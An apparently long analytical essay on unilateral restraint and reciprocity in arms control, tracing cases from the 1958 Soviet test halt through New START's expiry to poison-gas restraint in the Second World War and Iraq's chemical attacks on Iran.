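On March 31, 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and called on the United States and Britain to stop too. It had just finished a series of tests, and the Americans were about to start one. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, quotes an angry letter from President Eisenhower pointing this out. Even so, the Soviet offer is puzzling, because the United States was ahead in nuclear technology and a halt would have helped it stay ahead.

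Eisenhower went ahead with the planned tests and added more before agreeing in August to a halt that would begin on October 31. Both sides hurried to test as much as they could before then, and the Soviet Union carried out two more tests on November 1 and 3. A strict tit-for-tat player would have responded with its own tests, but Eisenhower overlooked the Soviet tests, and the two countries then went almost 34 months without an acknowledged nuclear test.

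Data from the last American tests before the halt showed that monitors could reliably detect underground explosions only above about 20 kilotons, rather than 5 as experts had thought. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima was about 15 kilotons, so a country might be able to test a bomb that powerful in secret. American negotiators therefore wanted many more inspections on Soviet territory, and the Soviet government resisted. At a summit in Vienna in June 1961, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, insisted on a limit of three a year.

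American intelligence had concluded in April that the Soviet Union was unlikely to have cheated, because exposure would have been too embarrassing. Fear of future cheating still weakened support for the moratorium in Washington. The Americans had also tested the moratorium's limits. In 1959, Eisenhower had secretly approved some nuclear experiments, each with a yield of less than a pound of TNT. After Vienna, Kennedy told congressional leaders that the main question was how to leave the talks while making the Soviets seem to blame.

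Moscow announced on August 30, 1961, that it would resume testing, which spared Kennedy from having to end the moratorium first. It held the first of its new tests two days later, and in October it exploded the largest bomb in history, at about 50 megatons. The United States began its own tests on September 15. According to historians whom McDonnell cites, those tests taught American scientists little because the laboratories had put them together at short notice. The side that ended the moratorium could choose when to resume testing and prepare for it, which is a practical reason for Osgood's rule about keeping the ability to respond.

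McDonnell attributes both the moratorium's success and its collapse to the same three conditions. At first it was unclear which side a halt would favor, leaders were thinking about the long term, and experts believed cheating would be hard to hide. By the summer of 1961 none of these was true. The explanation is plausible, but the Berlin crisis was worsening at the same time and might have ended the moratorium anyway.

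### Kennedy's pledge of 1963

Two years later, on June 10, 1963, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so." The State Department's *Editorial Note* gives this wording, which is narrower than some later accounts suggest. Bunn, for instance, describes a halt to all nuclear testing, but the United States continued to test underground. It also gave up little by making the pledge, because it had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous November.

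The Soviet Union responded quickly. Moscow newspapers printed the whole speech, and the government stopped jamming the radio broadcast of it. Five days later, according to the Clinton St. Quarterly, Khrushchev ordered a halt to strategic bomber production. By June 20 the two governments had agreed on a hotline. On July 25 negotiators initialed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Both sides later reduced their production of nuclear weapons material, cut military spending and pulled some troops back from the front lines in Europe.

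The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this the Kennedy experiment and treated it as a real test of ideas like Osgood's. Etzioni argued that it slowed in the autumn because it was working too well. The Soviet Union had begun to propose steps of its own, and Washington had to reciprocate or damage the improved relations. West Germany was objecting more and more bitterly, and an election year was approaching.

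This reading has several problems. In the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), Bunn points out that Etzioni missed further exchanges under President Johnson, so the experiment lasted longer than Etzioni thought. It is also doubtful that Kennedy was experimenting. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said many years later that the president had planned no initiatives beyond the speech, and that he himself had only recently heard of GRIT. Bidgood found Osgood's book listed in Kennedy's papers, but a man in Ann Arbor had mailed it in, so the listing doesn't show that Kennedy read it. The speech wasn't entirely unilateral either, because Kennedy's advisers had consulted the Soviets informally beforehand.

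The treaty has lasted 63 years, and none of its three original parties has tested in the atmosphere since. One reason may be that such tests are easy to detect, so the dispute over inspections didn't arise. But the treaty left underground testing legal, and most nuclear tests in history came after it.

### The renunciation of biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon unconditionally renounced biological weapons, announcing that the United States would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defense. The following February, he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The United States could already use nuclear weapons to deter attacks, and Nixon's advisers saw little military use for biological weapons. They also worried that these weapons, being cheap, might help poorer countries more than rich ones.

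The Soviet Union formally reciprocated in full by joining the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and prohibits developing or possessing these weapons. But the convention has no inspection system, and during the 1970s the Soviet Union secretly expanded its program, hiding much of it within Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug organization. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which officials blamed on contaminated meat. The West learned how large the program was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

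The American example failed partly because some Soviet scientists didn't believe it. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans had merely hidden their work better. Nixon's decision was also a single step with no follow-up, so it is not a full test of GRIT.

The United States did not rebuild its biological arsenal when it discovered that the Soviet Union had secretly kept a biological weapons program. It had never wanted the weapons much, and having them would not have protected anyone from Soviet anthrax. The restraint has lasted 57 years because it never depended on Soviet behavior. It protected outsiders from the American program but did not stop the Soviet one.

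### Gorbachev's test moratorium

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on August 6, 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt was to last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined. Gorbachev extended it several times, although the Americans kept testing. The Reagan administration argued that the Soviet Union had just completed its own tests, that nobody could verify a ban, and that the United States needed to test as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after more than 20 American tests.

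Gorbachev's persistence resembles GRIT, and *GRIT, Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War* (1997) examines whether he followed that strategy. The United States didn't stop testing in return, but his persistence did lead to monitoring and talks. In 1986 Soviet officials let American scientists set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site, which weakened the argument that a ban was impossible to check. Formal talks on testing began in November 1987, and the next year each government measured an explosion at the other's test site.

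In October 1991 Gorbachev announced another halt to nuclear testing, for one year. This time Congress responded with a law suspending American tests, and the United States held its last test on September 23, 1992. The offer was much the same as in 1985, but the Soviet Union was falling apart, and fewer Americans believed they needed new weapons to face it. Better monitoring probably also helped.

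The restraint that followed has lasted longer than any treaty on testing would suggest. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China signed but did not ratify it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position, but said it would not be the first to test. North Korea is the only country known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion this century.

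### The 1991 nuclear initiatives

On September 27, 1991, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield. It would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, remove nuclear weapons from surface ships and take its bombers off alert. It kept a small force in Europe. Gorbachev replied eight days later with similar cuts, and Yeltsin added to them in January. Bunn describes the result as the fastest reduction in nuclear weapons ever.

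Bush's offer was far larger than the cautious first steps Osgood recommended, but it carried little risk. American officials feared that Soviet warheads would go missing as the country broke up, and a reciprocal withdrawal gave Moscow a dignified reason to collect them. The United States also had less need for short-range weapons in Europe once Soviet troops began to leave.

Neither side arranged inspections, which made the steps faster but left them unverified. American officials have since complained that Russia didn't carry out everything it had promised. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, called Russia's lead in tactical weapons an "intolerable disadvantage" (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Most of the weapons both sides destroyed are gone for good, but the lack of verification has made the next agreement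 harder to reach.

### Statistical studies of the superpowers

Political scientists have tried to use event data to measure how often a friendly act gets a friendly reply, which a few famous episodes can't show. Researchers go through news reports, record what each government did to another, score each act on a scale from conflict to cooperation, and add up the scores for each period. One of the main collections covers 1948 to 1978, according to *Reciprocity in International Studies* (Crescenzi, Best and Kwon, 2010).

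Suppose the Soviet Union was unusually friendly to the United States in May. It might have been returning American friendliness in April, or Soviet officials might simply have been carrying on as they had in April. A simplified equation separates the two:

*S*ₜ = *aS*ₜ₋₁ + *bU*ₜ₋₁ + *cC*ₜ₋₁ + other influences

Here *S* is Soviet behavior toward the United States, *U* is American behavior toward the Soviet Union, and *C* is a measure of relations with China. The subscripts mark the current and previous periods. A large *a* means habit explains much of Soviet behavior, and a positive *b* means the Soviet Union reciprocated.

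Goldstein and Freeman (1991), in *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations*, found a fairly stable mix of habit and reciprocity in how all three countries behaved. Their book *Three-Way Street* covers 1948 to 1989 and describes relations as improving by "two steps forward, one step back." The three governments tended to answer cooperation with cooperation, and none became friendlier after hostile treatment. The United States tended to reciprocate more than the Soviet Union did. Goldstein and Freeman also concluded that the powers were past the point of returning to major hostility, which now looks far too optimistic.

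Sheen Rajmaira and Michael Ward used the same three-country approach in 1990 but found no short-term reciprocity. In their analysis, each country mainly followed its own past behavior, and relations drifted back toward a long-term norm after a crisis. Goldstein later found that reciprocity between the United States and China was weak, with each returning less than it received, and that habit was strong. Goldstein's formal model suggests that partial reciprocity can work almost as well as full reciprocity if both sides care about the future, a condition that generous tit-for-tat also depends on.

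Russell Leng studied international crises and found that states returned coercion more reliably than cooperation, so a friendly step of the kind GRIT proposes is less likely than a threat to be returned in kind. James Lebovic found that both superpowers were more willing to tolerate hostile acts after a period of cooperation, which supports Osgood's idea that early concessions can make later quarrels less dangerous.

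I would not rely much on the exact size of any of these effects. News reports miss secret acts, and scoring a troop movement and a trade deal on the same scale is partly guesswork. Yearly totals also don't show who moved first, and a shared event such as the end of a war can make two governments friendlier at the same time without either responding to the other.

### How signals go wrong

States also reciprocate weakly because they misread each other. Downs and Rocke studied tacit bargaining, in which a state tries to change another's policy through its actions rather than diplomacy. They simulated an arms race in which one state didn't know what kind of rival it faced. The rival might copy its moves, keep building whatever happened, or reciprocate cautiously. If both states had been adding ten missiles a year and one cut its increase to four, a cautious rival would cut its own to seven,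 halfway between ten and four.

The first state could easily mistake seven for a refusal, although the rival had moved. Downs and Rocke also gave their states a biased view of each other. They remark that a larger bias would have made tacit bargaining nearly impossible, while a smaller one would have been "historically naive." Bias does so much damage because it shrinks each successive reply. If each side matches the cuts it sees but sees only four fifths of the other's cuts, a cut of 100 missiles brings a reply of 80, then 64, then 51, and the exchange fades away even though neither side cheats.

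Détente, the easing of American and Soviet relations in the 1970s, seems to have broken down partly because each side thought the other was taking advantage of its restraint. Crescenzi and colleagues quote this view from Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane. Announcing a step in advance, as Osgood advised, makes it harder to overlook but doesn't make it more believable.

Better signals can't help in a deadlock, where one side prefers an arms race to mutual restraint. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson 1985) compared unilateral steps, tacit bargaining and negotiation under different preferences and kinds of uncertainty. Copying the rival fails in a deadlock, but the two sides may still reach a deal by bringing in another issue, such as trade.

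### Which cases people remember

Advocates of GRIT usually point to the exchanges of 1963 and 1991. Both began soon after a shock, and in each case the side that moved first could easily bear any resulting loss. The table lists the circumstances and results of all five cases.

| First step | Circumstances | Could the other side check? | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Soviet test halt, 1958** | Soviet tests just completed | Only in part | Halt until 1961 |
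| **US atmospheric test halt, 1963** | Eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis | Yes | Treaty and other steps |
| **US biological renunciation, 1969** | Weapons of little use to the US | No | Treaty, which Moscow secretly broke |
| **Soviet test halt, 1985** | American arms buildup | In part, and improving | No halt |
| **US tactical withdrawals, 1991** | Soviet Union breaking up | Hardly at all | Large cuts, with later disputes |

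The missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, so they might have reached a test ban without Kennedy's 1963 speech. In 1991 the Soviet government was short of money and losing control of its territory, so it had its own reasons to bring warheads home. Gorbachev's two test halts are the closest to a controlled comparison, and they suggest that the political situation matters more than the offer.

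Failures attract less attention than successes. In 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out missile tests that destroy satellites and scatter debris in orbit. Bunn notes that scores of countries had followed by mid-2023, but Russia and China had not. McDonnell deliberately includes a failure, Eisenhower's 1955 proposal that each superpower let the other photograph its territory from the air. The Soviet Union rejected it within two weeks. But McDonnell studies only three cases, drawn from a list of American attempts to cooperate, which could leave out Soviet offers that Washington ignored. Some successes are also missing from the record, because a government that quietly decides against a weapon may never say why.

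### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on February 5, 2026. It had restricted each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed launchers. In September 2025, President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to these limits for another year if the United States acted "in a similar spirit," according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*. President Trump at first called this a good idea but never gave a formal reply. On the day the treaty expired, he asked for a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty instead.

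Six days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would keep to the limits for as long as the United States did. This is conditional restraint toward a rival that has promised nothing. Russia gives up little by doing this, since its forces were already within the limits, and Lavrov said there was reason to think the Americans were in no hurry to exceed them.

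Compliance is again hard to check. Inspections under New START stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. Satellites can be used to count silos and submarines, but not the warheads inside each missile, and both countries have spare warheads they could load. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, warned senators that Russia could move faster if the Americans began to expand. Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*, reported for Russian state media that Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, acknowledged in July that Washington was not yet talking about a direct increase in warheads, but complained that it had confirmed its readiness to use its reserve capacity.

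The Russian offer did not address Washington's objections that New START left out tactical weapons and China, whose arsenal is growing quickly. China has more than 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Beijing argues that the two larger powers should make cuts first. A limit that satisfies Moscow may therefore leave Washington worried about China, but Beijing would gain little from joining one.

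By August, a source was telling the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in proposing anything more (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) described a more modest effort in October to let American and Chinese officials visit each other's nuclear sites. The American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and did not commit to reducing their arsenals, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026).

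### Testing "on an equal basis"

In late October 2025, Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He was promising to match them, but it was unclear what the United States would match. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, tests nuclear weapons, and that it already does so in many ways. Some people thought Trump meant explosions, while others thought he meant tests of missiles and other delivery systems. Statements by the vice president and the defense secretary didn't settle the question.

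Resuming full nuclear test explosions would probably help America's rivals. Specialists interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) expected other countries to follow and use their own tests to catch up. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests and China only 45, so China has more to learn from another one. Putin responded within days by asking officials to draw up proposals for possible Russian tests.

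The order also depends on the United States knowing what other countries are doing. American officials suspect China of testing in secret by decoupling, which means setting off a small bomb inside a large underground space that muffles the shock. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the United States set off an explosion in a Nevada tunnel on September 30, 2026, to help it recognize such tests. The NNSA (2026), which looks after the American nuclear stockpile, said it had used only chemical explosives. Until monitors can reliably tell whether a muffled explosion has taken place, the United States could test "on an equal basis" in response to a test that never happened.

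## Poison gas in the Second World War

The superpowers made their unilateral cuts in peacetime, when a government that misjudged its rival usually had time to recover. Germany and the Western Allies fought a total war between 1939 and 1945 with large stocks of poison gas on both sides, yet neither started a gas war against the other. The same governments had also pledged not to bomb civilians or use submarines to attack merchant ships without warning. Both pledges collapsed within a year, so the war is a rare chance to compare the lasting restraint on gas with limits that failed.

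### A ban with conditions

The Geneva Protocol of June 17, 1925, prohibits the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war but lets countries make and store them. Zanders (2026), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, traces the protocol to a conference on the arms trade, where the United States proposed a ban on exporting gas. Countries without much of a chemical industry feared the ban would leave them at the mercy of those that could make their own gas. The Italian delegate, General de Marinis, argued that an export ban meant little unless every state also gave up using gas, and the conference adopted a separate agreement on use.

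The parties agreed to be bound "as between themselves", which Zanders reads as making the Protocol a contract. A party could still use gas against a state that had not joined, or against rebels or the people of a colony, and it could reply in kind if another party used gas first. Many governments wrote these limits into reservations when they joined. According to the list of parties in *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous* (1925), France, the Soviet Union, Britain and Iraq declared that the ban would bind them only toward other parties and would cease to bind them toward any enemy whose forces or allies broke it. Germany, Poland and Iran joined without reservations.

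NTI's *Geneva Protocol* points out that for many states the ban was therefore a promise not to use gas first. The Protocol also had no system for checking compliance. Read literally, the words about allies could even have released Britain from its promise to Germany once Germany's ally Japan was using gas in China, but Britain never took advantage of this. Zanders contrasts the Protocol with the later conventions on biological and chemical weapons, whose parties promise "never under any circumstances" to do what the conventions ban. Most states have since withdrawn their reservations to the Protocol.

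The United States did not ratify the Protocol until 1975. *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II* describes how the army's Chemical Warfare Service helped stop ratification in the Senate, with support from the American Chemical Society and veterans' groups. The head of the service, General Amos Fries, saw disarmament as a communist plot. Japan had not ratified the Protocol either.

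### Pledges, threats and exceptions

When war broke out in 1939, Britain and Germany exchanged promises not to use gas first. The United States had no treaty commitment, but on June 8, 1943, President Roosevelt declared that it would use gas only if its enemies used it first. He promised to respond to such an attack with "full and swift retaliation in kind" against ports, munitions centers and other military targets throughout the offending country, according to a wire report in Papers Past's *Gas Warfare*. The Evening Post's *German Repudiation* (1943) reported that Berlin radio denied the Axis was planning to use gas and suggested that Roosevelt wanted an alibi for using it himself. A threat to retaliate can look like preparation for an attack, even when paired with a promise not to strike first.

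The Allies also kept the power to decide whether an enemy had used gas. In May 1943 two members of Parliament asked Winston Churchill to have neutral observers confirm any German gas attack before Britain retaliated. According to Hansard (1943), the record of parliamentary debates, Churchill refused and told them he trusted the Russians to supply true information. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, recounts that Churchill's military chiefs were less trusting and had been alarmed the year before, when he promised Stalin that Britain would retaliate for any German gas attack on Soviet forces. Britain could not check a Soviet claim, so a false report could have started a gas war.

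Italy did use gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries had joined the Protocol, Ethiopia only weeks before Italy invaded. Japan used it in China. In June 1942, Roosevelt warned in *Statement on Japanese Use of Poison Gas* (1942) that if Japan persisted, he would treat its attacks on China as attacks on the United States and retaliate in full. In March 1943 he was still checking reports that Japan was using gas again, according to the press article *Poison gas (4-24-43)* (1943). The United States never carried out the threat.

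Germany murdered more than two million prisoners with gas, most of them Jews. This was genocide rather than a way of fighting the war, but it shows that Germany's leaders had no moral objection to poison gas that could explain why they didn't use it on the battlefield.

### What each explanation predicts

If fear of retaliation prevented a gas war, armies should have used gas against enemies who couldn't reply in kind and held back against those who could. The gas attacks on Ethiopia and China fit this pattern, since neither country could do much to reply. Germany's caution toward the Allies fits too. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, testified after the war that the army depended so heavily on horses that Allied gas would have crippled its supply lines, according to Trench Art's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War That Didn’t Happen*. The scientist Otto Ambros had also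 given Hitler an exaggerated account of what an Allied counterattack would do, so the deterrent worked partly because German leaders overestimated it.

Fear of retaliation explains American restraint in the Pacific less well. Japanese troops fought from caves and tunnels, and an American general, Alden Waitt, judged gas "the most promising of all weapons" for overcoming them, as quoted in The American Legion's *The World's Red Line*. Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that fear cannot explain American restraint here because there was no threat of retaliation. This is too simple for most of the war, since using gas in the Pacific might have provoked Japan to use more of it in China or led to a gas war in Europe, where Germany could reach British cities. But Germany surrendered in May 1945, while American troops were still fighting on Okinawa, and the United States still did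 not use gas. Japan surrendered in August, so it remains unknown whether the United States would have used gas in an invasion.

Price and Tannenwald think part of the answer is a norm, a shared belief that using gas is unacceptable. If they are right, we would expect governments to have sometimes held back even when gas was useful and fairly safe to use, and to have treated it differently from equally cruel weapons, such as the flamethrowers American troops used to burn Japanese soldiers alive in caves.

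In their account, public and legal opposition between the wars kept gas from becoming a standard weapon, which left armies poorly prepared to use it. This opposition also made any use of gas a political threshold. Leaders feared crossing it in a way they did not fear the next incendiary raid, though incendiaries could be just as horrible. They do not attribute leaders' restraint simply to a belief that gas was wrong. Fear of retaliation was real, but the norm influenced which kind of retaliation people feared most.

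This argument is hard to test because much of the evidence for the norm's strength is the same restraint the norm is supposed to explain. The norm also failed to protect Ethiopia, even though Ethiopia was a party to the Protocol.

Legro looks instead at what each armed service considered the right way to fight. His theory predicts that a service will seize on an enemy's accident as a reason to escalate if the forbidden weapon suits its plans, and will play the accident down if the weapon doesn't.

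Few military leaders wanted to use gas. Many British army officers had disliked it in the First World War because it brought civilian chemists into their affairs and complicated the battlefield. The Royal Air Force did not want gas bombs to take space from explosives and incendiaries. German generals planned rapid armored advances, and gas would have clogged their supply lines and left them with casualties who needed intensive care.

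In one of the accidents that Legro collected, Polish troops used mustard gas to defend a bridge at Jasło in September 1939, killing several Germans. The German army correctly assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In another, German commanders received five reports of Soviet gas attacks in the summer of 1941. Twelve soldiers had mustard wounds, but the commanders decided that there might have been a single gas bomb and let the matter drop.

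In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs in the Italian port of Bari. The gas spread through the water and over the town. Legro writes that the raid killed some 1,000 civilians as well as soldiers, many of them by gas. The Allies censored the news, and when secrecy became impossible they prepared a statement repeating that they would not use gas first. At Anzio, according to one British official's later account, a German shell released gas from an Allied depot toward the German lines. The Allied commander quickly explained that it was an accident, and his German counterpart believed him.

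Fear could also explain most of this, because a commander who dreads a gas war has good reason to overlook an accident. British policy toward Japan supports Legro better. In 1942 the army wanted to ignore Japanese gas attacks in China because India was vulnerable. By 1944 India was no longer at risk, yet the British chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence of Japanese gas attacks.

### Submarines and bombers

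Legro's comparison with the two limits that failed is a harder test because the governments, the war and the stakes were the same. The table simplifies the record for Britain and Germany.

| | Limit in 1939 | British forces | German forces | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Submarine attacks on merchant ships** | Treaty rules, reaffirmed in 1936 | Saw submarines as a weapon for weaker navies | Trained submarine crews to attack trade | Germany largely dropped the limit by October 1939, Britain in spring 1940 |
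| **Bombing of civilians** | An understanding, but no treaty | Air force built around bombing the enemy's homeland | Air force built mainly to support the army | Britain escalated first, and both sides then bombed cities |
| **Poison gas** | Geneva Protocol and exchanged pledges | Little interest | Little interest | No gas war between them |

On the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the passenger liner *Athenia* northwest of Ireland, killing 112 people. Hitler had ordered strict restraint because he hoped to avoid a long conflict with Britain. The captain, Fritz-Julius Lemp, claimed to have mistaken the liner for an armed ship, although the evening was clear and he was close enough to see that it had no guns. Legro blames Lemp's training, which had taught submarine crews to be aggressive and never miss a chance. Britain called the sinking deliberate and took defensive measures.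 German submariners then cited those measures when they asked for permission to attack freely.

In December 1939 a British captain in a similar position did the opposite. When his submarine, *Salmon*, found the German liner *Bremen* 2,000 yards away, he surfaced and ordered it to stop, as the rules required. A German aircraft chased the submarine off. The *Bremen* was carrying troops, so *Salmon* could lawfully have torpedoed it without surfacing.

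The roles were reversed in the air war. British bombers attacked Mönchengladbach in May 1940, and Hitler dismissed the first raids as a mistake. On August 24, twelve German bombers missed their targets east of London and hit the city, killing four people. There was good reason to suspect an accident, but Churchill sent about 100 bombers to Berlin the next day. He had already asked in July about being ready to bomb Berlin by September 1. The British air force had been pressing for such attacks since the invasion of France, and for two decades its leaders had taught that bombing could break an enemy's will to fight.

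People on both sides dreaded bombing before the war, but fear of retaliation did not save cities. The formal strength of a rule did not decide the outcome either. All the major powers accepted the submarine rules, while the United States and Japan stayed outside the Geneva Protocol. Legro's explanation fits the three cases best, though it accounts for who broke a limit first better than for what happened next. German airmen were less enthusiastic about bombing cities than their British rivals, but they bombed London heavily from September 1940 once their leaders wanted revenge. Germany had also bombed Warsaw and Rotterdam by then, and historians still dispute whether those cities counted as defended and therefore permissible targets.

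Strategic interests may account for some of what Legro attributes to culture. Britain had few other ways to hurt Germany in 1940, and it had reason to dislike submarines because it depended on sea trade. Legro replies that until the late 1930s the Royal Navy expected its main enemy to be Japan, another island nation that depended on shipping, yet never seriously considered using submarines to blockade it.

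Poor preparation does not easily explain why the United States refrained from using gas. Kleber and Birdsell (1966), in *The Chemical Warfare Service*, call it a great paradox that America was unprepared for gas in the First World War, when armies used it, and prepared in the Second, when they did not. The army had a branch devoted to chemical weapons, but it spent the war on smoke, flamethrowers, incendiaries and mortars because national policy allowed gas only in retaliation. American restraint therefore resulted more from a decision by national leaders than British or German restraint did.

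Legro treats the explanations as partly compatible. In *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (2000), he lists several reasons for German restraint: many of the newest agents were not ready when the war began, conventional attacks were succeeding, and raw materials later ran short. He also accepts that fear of Allied retaliation significantly influenced the armed forces. Fear seems to have mattered most between enemies who could both use gas, while distaste and poor preparation kept accidents from starting a gas war that neither side wanted.

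### What soldiers wanted and what leaders did

Ordinary soldiers were much more willing to use gas than their governments were. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2024) draws on a declassified 1944 survey of a representative sample of enlisted American soldiers in Hawaii. Up to 91% supported using chemical weapons against Japan, including 24% who favored using them first and 67% who favored them only in retaliation.

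Most of these soldiers thus agreed with Roosevelt's policy of no first use, but very few objected to gas under all circumstances. The condition that the enemy use gas first was also a weak barrier, because Japan had already used it in China and a soldier could reasonably think the time for retaliation had come. The soldiers didn't retaliate with gas because the decision wasn't theirs to make.

Some of the soldiers had been exposed to tear gas in training, which lowered their support for chemical weapons. Tear gas is far milder than mustard gas, so even limited experience of chemical weapons seems to have made them less attractive. This complicates the idea that preparing for a weapon makes people want to use it, since planning gas attacks may have that effect but breathing gas in training apparently had the opposite one.

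Peacetime polls may make the norm look stronger than it is. Blair, Chu and Schwartz (2021), in *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons*, used indirect questioning to estimate that 10% to 17% of Americans misstate their views on using chemical weapons when asked directly. But Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too Brutal for War*, found that people often preferred operations with weapons they regarded as more acceptable, even when the alternative was more effective or would kill fewer people.

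If most people in an organization would drop a limit as soon as an enemy gave them cause, the limit depends on whoever decides that the enemy has done so. An AI company could be in a similar position if its chief executive had promised not to weaken safeguards first, but most of its staff saw them as a handicap and were waiting for a rival to weaken its own. The analogy is loose, but the sinking of the *Athenia* suggests that such a company should worry about what its staff will do before anyone asks the chief executive.

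Leaders were sometimes less cautious than their military advisers. In July 1944, after German flying bombs had begun to hit London, Churchill asked his military planners to consider using gas against Germany. The chiefs of staff advised against it because, according to Legro, they did not want gas to displace the explosives and incendiaries they believed were working. This objection was practical and would have disappeared if they had come to think gas worked better.

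In the last months of the war, the German army took great care to move its gas stocks away from the advancing Allies, to avoid giving them a pretext to use their own gas. An accident at a depot in April 1945 contaminated the land for 20 kilometers around. The high command suggested telling the Allies where the stocks were, but Hitler refused. Legro also cites the historian Frederic Brown's suggestion that Hitler may have ordered gas attacks near the end of the war and that his officers and officials did not carry them out.

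## Iran's response to Iraqi chemical attacks

Unlike Britain and Germany, Iran could not have answered a gas attack with gas during most of its war with Iraq, from 1980 to 1988, though people often cite it as a case of pure restraint. The Berkley Center's *Religion and the Iranian Nuclear Question*, for example, links Iran's refusal to reply in kind to a religious ruling and puts its losses to gas at more than 50,000 troops. The ruling may be real, but that toll is about ten times a more common estimate, and Iran was making mustard gas before the war ended.

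### Six years of gas attacks

Iran dates the first Iraqi chemical attack to January 1981, but an independent report from August 1982 described tear gas. Iraq began using lethal agents in 1983, after Iran had driven the Iraqi army back across the border and begun massed infantry attacks on Iraqi lines. Mustard gas, which burns the skin and lungs, helped break up these attacks. By 1984 Iraq was also using tabun, a nerve agent.

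Iranian troops had almost no protection against chemical weapons. *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War*, by the historian Jean Pascal Zanders and published by The Trench, describes their equipment. In April 1984 Iran ordered 5,000 gas masks from an East German company because they cost only $12 each, but they turned out to be half-masks for paint sprayers. UN specialists saw members of the Revolutionary Guards, a force separate from the regular army, handling unexploded chemical bombs in household rubber gloves.

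Iran first complained to the UN on November 3, 1983. It sent 15 more letters before the secretary-general dispatched investigators the following March, according to *Letter dated 30 July 2002* (Iran's Mission to the United Nations, 2002), a partisan account that quotes UN documents at length. The investigators confirmed that Iranians had been attacked with mustard gas and tabun. The Security Council condemned the attacks without naming the attacker. *Iraq once devastated Iran with chemical weapons as the world stood by* (Asadzade, 2024) recounts that the Council did not name Iraq until March 1986, and did so in a statement, which carried less legal weight than a resolution would have. Iraq's foreign minister complained that the Council was concentrating on "secondary issues."

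Many governments were more worried about an Iranian victory than about Iraq's use of gas. The United States knew about the attacks and still gave Iraq maps and images of Iranian positions. In 1984 Washington condemned Iraq's use of gas, and export controls on the necessary chemicals tightened. But Iraq had already built its program on the open market, as Wilson Center's *Part III* points out, so the tighter controls mainly hindered Iran.

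Iraq then began gassing towns. In June 1987 its aircraft attacked Sardasht, in western Iran, killing 130 people and injuring about 8,000. In March 1988 Iraqi forces gassed Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq that Iranian troops had just entered. A Kurdish researcher cited by The Trench counted at least 3,200 dead residents, while Iran put the number above 5,500. Some American officials suggested that Iran shared the blame, a claim that investigators have since discredited. In May the Security Council said in a resolution that it expected "both sides" to refrain from using chemical weapons.

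By then Iraq was firing long-range missiles at Tehran, and about a quarter of the city's people had fled. Between April and July, Iraqi troops used nerve agents in a series of offensives and regained all the territory they had lost since 1983. Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, the acting commander of Iran's armed forces, later said that Iran could have done nothing if Iraq had struck the city of Tabriz as it had struck Halabja. Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, Iran's supreme leader, accepted a ceasefire in July and gave Iraq's chemical weapons as one of his reasons. Iran was also running short of money and volunteers.

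The fighting ended on August 20. Six days later, *Security Council resolution 620 (1988)* condemned the use of gas in the war, again without naming Iraq. The UN Security Council also promised to consider "appropriate and effective measures" if anyone used chemical weapons in the future.

### What Iran threatened

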